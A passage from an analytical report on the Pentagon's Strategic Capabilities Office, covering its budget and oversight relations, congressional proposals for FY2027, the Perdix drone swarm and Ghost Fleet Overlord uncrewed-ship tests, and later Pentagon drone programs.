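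Putting the innovation offices under the CTO does not give that official control over the services' money. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), published four weeks after Hegseth's memo, found that the CTO had no legal authority to certify the services' budgets, meaning to formally judge whether they adequately fund the department's priorities. Officials in the CTO's office told GAO that they saw only top-line figures and generally had less than two weeks to review them. When combatant commands wanted a technology that no service had budgeted for, the officials had to rely on persuasion. They gave the example of the Joint Fires Network, where the CTO's office had to lead development of the prototype because it was unclear which service would.

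The services disagreed, and Air Force officials told GAO that the CTO's office already received more data than it had the resources to analyze. If they are right, giving the office more authority over budgets would help little unless it also had more staff.

GAO also described an earlier attempt by the CTO's office to run prototypes for several services at once. The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, created in 2021, paid the services to develop projects that the office selected. Navy officials complained that some of the projects did not match their priorities. Army officials thought the program was "free money" until they learned that cuts elsewhere in their research budget would offset it. The department proposed canceling the program in 2025. Yet by the office's count, 19 of the 23 projects it funded in fiscal year 2023 ended up in a service's program of record. The CTO's lack of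 formal power evidently causes resentment and delay, but it has not prevented most such projects from moving to the services.

The CTO can protect SCO's budget and settle its disputes with DARPA or DIU, but cannot make the Navy buy SCO's ships. The deputy secretary is better placed to do that, which gives SCO a practical reason to keep its connection to the deputy.

### What has happened since

Michael told senators in May 2026 that the department had "consolidated" the six organizations under his leadership, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* uses the softer phrase "operationally aligned". Neither statement settles whether SCO has legally become a field activity, which remains unconfirmed. It is also unknown whether Michael completed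 the reviews of the six organizations that were due in early July, or whether any findings are public. Much of a review of SCO would probably be classified.

Congress has considered giving the CTO more power. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*, which appears to describe the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, lists authority for the CTO to direct the services on research, development and testing. For fiscal 2027, a House subcommittee proposed the budget certification that GAO had recommended. The text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the services and defense agencies to send their research budgets to the CTO before the budgets went to the Pentagon's comptroller. The secretary would have to tell Congress which budgets the CTO had not certified as adequate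 and what the secretary proposed to do about them.

This would give SCO only limited help, because the proposal covers just the three early budget stages in which DARPA works, and the money a service needs to take over a finished prototype comes later. Another House provision is more relevant to handovers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that it would let portfolio acquisition executives move up to 10 percent of their research and development money into buying successful prototypes. The services' own officials would still decide whether to do so.

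The Senate's bill is less favorable to the CTO. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) limits the under secretary's travel funds in two sections. Field says the Senate uses such limits elsewhere in the bill to make officials meet set objectives. The bill would also allow, but not require, a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Such a command could give SCO's drone prototypes a powerful advocate, although the Air and Space Forces Association has warned that it might slow the integration of drones with other aircraft.

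The fiscal 2027 act was apparently still unfinished in early December 2026. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its version on June 4. The Senate committee approved its own on June 15. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to the leaders of both committees about the bill, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists committee and floor action but no final text.

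SCO does not appear in Field's list of organizational changes or in the Senate bill's section headings on research, acquisition and Pentagon management. Congress could still change the office's position, since a section can affect an office without naming it in the heading, and much of Congress's business on secret programs is handled in a classified annex. Unless the final act amends section 233, the deputy secretary will keep a legal claim on SCO that Hegseth's memo could not remove.

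## What the office added to military autonomy and how analysts judge it

Both sides in the 2019 dispute over SCO's place in the Pentagon said they wanted its work to continue. Outsiders can partly judge whether that work deserved to continue from two autonomy projects, Perdix and Ghost Fleet Overlord. Perdix was a swarm of very small drones, and Ghost Fleet Overlord was a pair of commercial ships that SCO converted to sail without crews. Most of the public information about both projects comes from the organizations that ran the tests, so it is more reliable about what happened than about how much it mattered.

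### The Perdix swarm

In October 2016, three Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) ran the test with Naval Air Systems Command, and the Department of Defense called it one of the world's largest micro-drone swarms. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for more than 20 minutes, according to SCO's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the original drone, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for the military in 2013. SCO kept upgrading it with commercial components and had reached the sixth version by the time of the test.

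Perdix was a new drone, but the fighters ejected it from their ordinary flare dispensers, the part of the project that most resembled SCO's other repurposing work. The drones had to survive ejection at Mach 0.6 in air at minus 10 degrees Celsius. Air Force test pilots had first dropped them from F-16 flare canisters in 2014, and a swarm of 20, a fifth the size of the China Lake swarm, flew during an exercise in Alaska in September 2015.

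Operators could not steer 100 drones individually, so they chose "plays", such as watching a field, and the drones coordinated with each other to carry them out. Each drone communicated with the others and none was the leader, so the group could adjust when drones dropped out or joined. The Perdix swarm could not choose its own mission or change the play. SCO presented this limit as an advantage, because operators could predict what the swarm would do without managing every aircraft. Roper also stressed that people would always be "in the loop" in the department's future networks.

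The drones coordinated, but within narrow bounds. Roper called them "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain", which suggests more intelligence than they needed to hold a formation and divide up a set task. SCO expected the seventh version to have "more advanced autonomy". The department did not report how many of the 103 drones survived the launch or whether anyone tried to jam their radio links. Jamming would be an obvious countermeasure in a war because the drones depend on communicating with one another to make decisions.

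SCO planned to hand Perdix over to existing service programs and asked DIUx, as DIU was then called, to help find a manufacturer. The department's stated goal was batches of up to 1,000 drones, while the goal in SCO's fact sheet was 1,000 within the year. DIUx normally looked for products that companies already sold, but for Perdix it needed companies that could copy a government laboratory's design.

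It is unconfirmed whether DIUx found a manufacturer for Perdix or whether any military service adopted it. Perdix is therefore good evidence that SCO could get a large swarm into the air within a few years, but not that the military went on to use it.

### Converting ships for Ghost Fleet Overlord

SCO bought two large vessels in 2017, as Navy Times' *US Navy, Pentagon to test large unmanned ships as program winds down* reported, and began the Overlord program in 2018. The ships, which it named Ranger and Nomad, were designed for the oil and gas industry. Many of their functions were already automated, and they needed only a small crew.

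The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys the Navy's ships, describes how the Overlord vessels were converted into uncrewed ships in *Strategic Capabilities Office transfers Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels to U.S. Navy* (2022). Industry teams installed sensors and software so that each ship could detect other traffic and steer around it. They automated more of the ship's machinery and made it more reliable, because nobody would be aboard to fix faults. They also built the communications that let sailors ashore give the ship its mission. Later changes to the decks made it easier to install sensors and other equipment.

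In October 2020 Ranger sailed from the Gulf Coast to California. Lopez (2021) reported in *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz* that it operated autonomously about 97 percent of the time. Nomad made a similar voyage the next year, according to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021).

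| Trial | Distance | Share in autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger, Gulf Coast to California, October 2020 | More than 4,700 nautical miles | About 97 percent of the time |
| Exercise Dawn Blitz, December 2020 | About 950 nautical miles | About 98 percent of the time under way |
| Nomad, Gulf Coast to California, announced June 2021 | 4,421 nautical miles | 98 percent of the distance |

Over the whole program, the two ships covered 28,982 nautical miles in autonomous mode.

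Both ships had people on board for the long voyages. Luis Molina, SCO's deputy director, said Nomad carried a skeleton crew for safety. Navy Times called Ranger's trip the first time an unmanned ship had crossed the Panama Canal's locks, but its crew was steering, and Nomad also went through the canal in manual mode.

The percentages measure how long the software was in control, but not how difficult its task was or how often someone had to correct it. Much of each voyage was in open water, and people took over in the canal, one of the most confined parts of the route. The shorter Dawn Blitz trial may be better evidence of military usefulness. In that exercise, an Overlord ship worked with other Navy vessels for the first time, followed the international rules for avoiding collisions, and practiced holding its position.

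### What the Navy did with the ships

SCO formally handed Ranger and Nomad over to the Navy on March 3, 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) quotes Captain Pete Small, who managed the Navy's uncrewed ships, as saying the service was getting them "free of charge." He said SCO had invested about $370 million over three years in the ships and their onboard technology, such as the control software. The Navy also bought two more Overlord vessels with its own money, which suggests more interest than accepting free ships would. Many of SCO's staff were to move to the Navy team, bringing their knowledge with them.

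The ships then joined the Rim of the Pacific exercise in 2022. Overlord vessels later deployed to the Western Pacific, including Japan and Australia, where they exercised with the Australian navy. The U.S. Navy's *Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels (OUSV)* (2025) says that contractors operate them alongside two Navy units to develop tactics for future uncrewed ships. By August 2025 the Navy had retired Nomad, while Ranger and a newer ship, Mariner, were based at Port Hueneme in California. The Navy still listed the fourth ship, Vanguard, as under construction, although in July 2021 Small had expected both Mariner and Vanguard by the end of fiscal year 2022.

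Overlord passed a test often applied to SCO's projects, because the Navy took it over and kept using it. But the Navy used the ships mainly for experiments. It had wanted its large uncrewed ships to launch missiles, but in 2021 lawmakers were unwilling to arm vessels whose autonomy and self-defense were still unproven.

### Sea Hunter, built without a crew in mind

DARPA took a different approach, working with the Office of Naval Research to lead the project that produced Sea Hunter and its sister ship Seahawk, which were uncrewed from the start. They are much smaller than SCO's Overlord ships. The U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) gives their length as 41 meters and their displacement as 142 metric tons, while the Overlord ships are about 59 meters long and displace 673 metric tons.

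SCO's method fairly quickly gave the Navy a large ship to experiment with. Small said the Navy needed SCO's ships in addition to its smaller ones because the larger ships had the necessary endurance and room for equipment. Molina added that the larger ships' control systems were more complicated, so the team learned things from automating them that it could not have learned on a smaller vessel.

Converting a ship has a lasting drawback, though, because SCO's ships were built with space and equipment for a crew. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares nonpartisan reports for members of Congress, notes that uncrewed craft can cost less than crewed ones because they need neither. A purpose-built vessel can leave both out, and DARPA has pursued that idea further with its No Manning Required Ship, which the Navy planned to take over in fiscal year 2026.

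The DARPA and SCO approaches had nearly the same outcome. The same Navy program office took over both pairs of ships, used them as prototypes and sent them to many of the same exercises. Sea Hunter and Seahawk mostly served as sensor platforms that extended what crewed ships could see and helped look for submarines. The vessels differ too much in size and purpose to show which approach gives better value. However, the Navy took over DARPA's ships despite their more experimental origins, and SCO's more practical starting point did not lead directly to a fleet.

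The Navy has since looked for other ships. In 2025 it merged its planned medium and large types into one program, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, and canceled that competition within about a year. Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told senators in April that the Navy had done "years of valuable testing" with Overlord and Sea Hunter. They said industry's products were now mature enough for the Navy to buy vessels through a competitive marketplace instead of funding more prototypes. Companies that succeed in trials at sea become eligible for production contracts, and the Navy hopes to have the first vessels in fiscal year 2027. In May, the U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven companies for the trials.

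Rebecca Gassler runs the Navy's acquisition of robotic and autonomous systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque directs surface warfare on the Navy staff. Both had good reason to present the change as progress, but their account is plausible. SCO and DARPA gave the Navy several years of practice with ships that no company was then selling to it in quantity, and companies may now be able to supply them. Gassler and Trinque did not say which lessons from Overlord shaped the new requirements, so the size of SCO's contribution is hard to judge, though it is easier to see in the Navy's experience than in the ships it has.

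### What Congress and its advisers have concluded

The Congressional Research Service and GAO wrote their reports on uncrewed ships to examine the Navy, not to evaluate SCO's autonomy work. Most of their criticism concerns the programs that came after SCO's prototypes.

The Congressional Research Service's 2026 report comes closest to crediting SCO. Its author, Ronald O'Rourke, writes that the Navy's current efforts build partly on SCO's work. He also records that Congress questioned whether the engines on the medium and large ships the Navy was planning could run reliably across an ocean, and whether the technology for autonomous operation was mature. Ranger and Nomad's voyages partly answered the first question, though each ship had people aboard who could presumably have dealt with a breakdown.

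An earlier Congressional Research Service report, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024), suggested that the large ships the Navy intended to buy might be more accurately called "optionally or lightly manned" than "unmanned", because they might sometimes carry a few people, especially at first. That description fits SCO's prototypes just as well. Lopez's article for the Pentagon called optionally manned vessels a stepping stone that would help sailors get used to autonomy.

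GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the Navy had worked on such systems for decades with "limited success transitioning these efforts into acquisition programs". GAO blamed turnover among senior leaders and an organization built around traditional ships and aircraft, which left little money for robotic systems. The report is the public version of a classified 2025 report, for which GAO interviewed more than 200 officials.

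In one of GAO's examples, the Navy fully defined its requirements for the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel early in the program, an approach that GAO associates with long delays and equipment that is out of date when it arrives. SCO's Overlord ships were supposed to be test beds for this program and its medium-sized counterpart. If GAO is right, the Navy had left itself little room to use the practical lessons SCO was supplying. SCO can choose which service to work with, so it bears some responsibility for a poor match, but it could not rewrite the Navy's requirements.

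Congress has criticized SCO more directly. The 2019 defense authorization act, passed while Republicans controlled the House, called for a Pentagon study of eliminating the office. In June 2019, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that SCO had drifted from its original purpose and "undertaken projects with questionable technical merit and operational utility", as Breaking Defense reported.

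The complaint was serious, but it is hard to apply to either Perdix or Overlord. The quoted criticism names no project. The committee could have had Perdix in mind, since it had already flown. Overlord had started only the year before and had not yet made its long voyages.

No one publicly addressed the committee's concerns project by project. The military commands' memos that year supported SCO's operational utility more than its technical merit. Congress responded with the 2020 act, which kept the office but set up the team to improve it. Breaking Defense linked that step to the Senate's concerns.

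### Where the large drone programs went

SCO demonstrated a large drone swarm in 2016, but the Pentagon gave other organizations the job of fielding drones in large numbers. DIU ran Replicator, a program announced in 2023 to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. In 2025 the work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command.

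For fiscal year 2027 the department requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 20 times its request for what appears to be SCO's main budget line. Only $1.0 billion of this was discretionary money, which Congress provides through its annual spending bills. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

Congress has shown little sign of providing close to the full amount. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee each backed the $1.0 billion in their authorization bills, which set policy and recommend funding levels. The House Appropriations Committee included the same sum in its bill, which would supply the money. The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed limiting DAWG's funds until the department submitted overdue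 reports.

The Senate Appropriations Committee was more generous. Its *Defense, 2027* lists an "additional" $3 billion in annual money for DAWG, spread across the services. If this is on top of the original $1.0 billion, the total would be $4 billion, or about 7 percent of the request. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that important defense work needs steady yearly funding. It noted that the department had committed only half the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

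Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said on November 23 that Congress was "out of time" for another reconciliation bill (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Congress had not yet settled the annual appropriations either. DAWG may still receive more than SCO does, but the $54.6 billion was a request, not its budget.

CDAO is yet another office working on drone swarms, through its Swarm Forge project. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring such work together. Hegseth announced the command on September 30 and set up a team called Project Agincourt to create it. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) had reported in June that the Senate's defense bill included a similar command, which a four-star general would lead.

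Owen West took leave as DIU's director to lead the team. Its second-in-command, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL who led the development of uncrewed systems for a special operations unit. Both report directly to Hegseth. In a November 30 memo that Vincent obtained, they set a deadline of January 7, 2027, for sending the president a nominee to command the organization. They want it to begin operating by October 1.

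Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and West and Strasiser plan to discuss its powers to buy equipment with Congress by the end of December. A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not act, they wrote, the defense secretary can delegate authorities he already has. The headquarters might then start work on time, but with less power than Hegseth promised.

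SCO has no confirmed role in any of these efforts. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention the office, and DefenseScoop's report of Dryer's May talk does not mention Replicator or DAWG. One explanation is that SCO makes a few prototypes at a time, whereas these programs are meant to put large numbers of drones into use. But the Pentagon chose DIU, which is also a prototyping office, to run Replicator. SCO could be contributing through classified projects, staff who have moved elsewhere, or designs that were transferred under other names.
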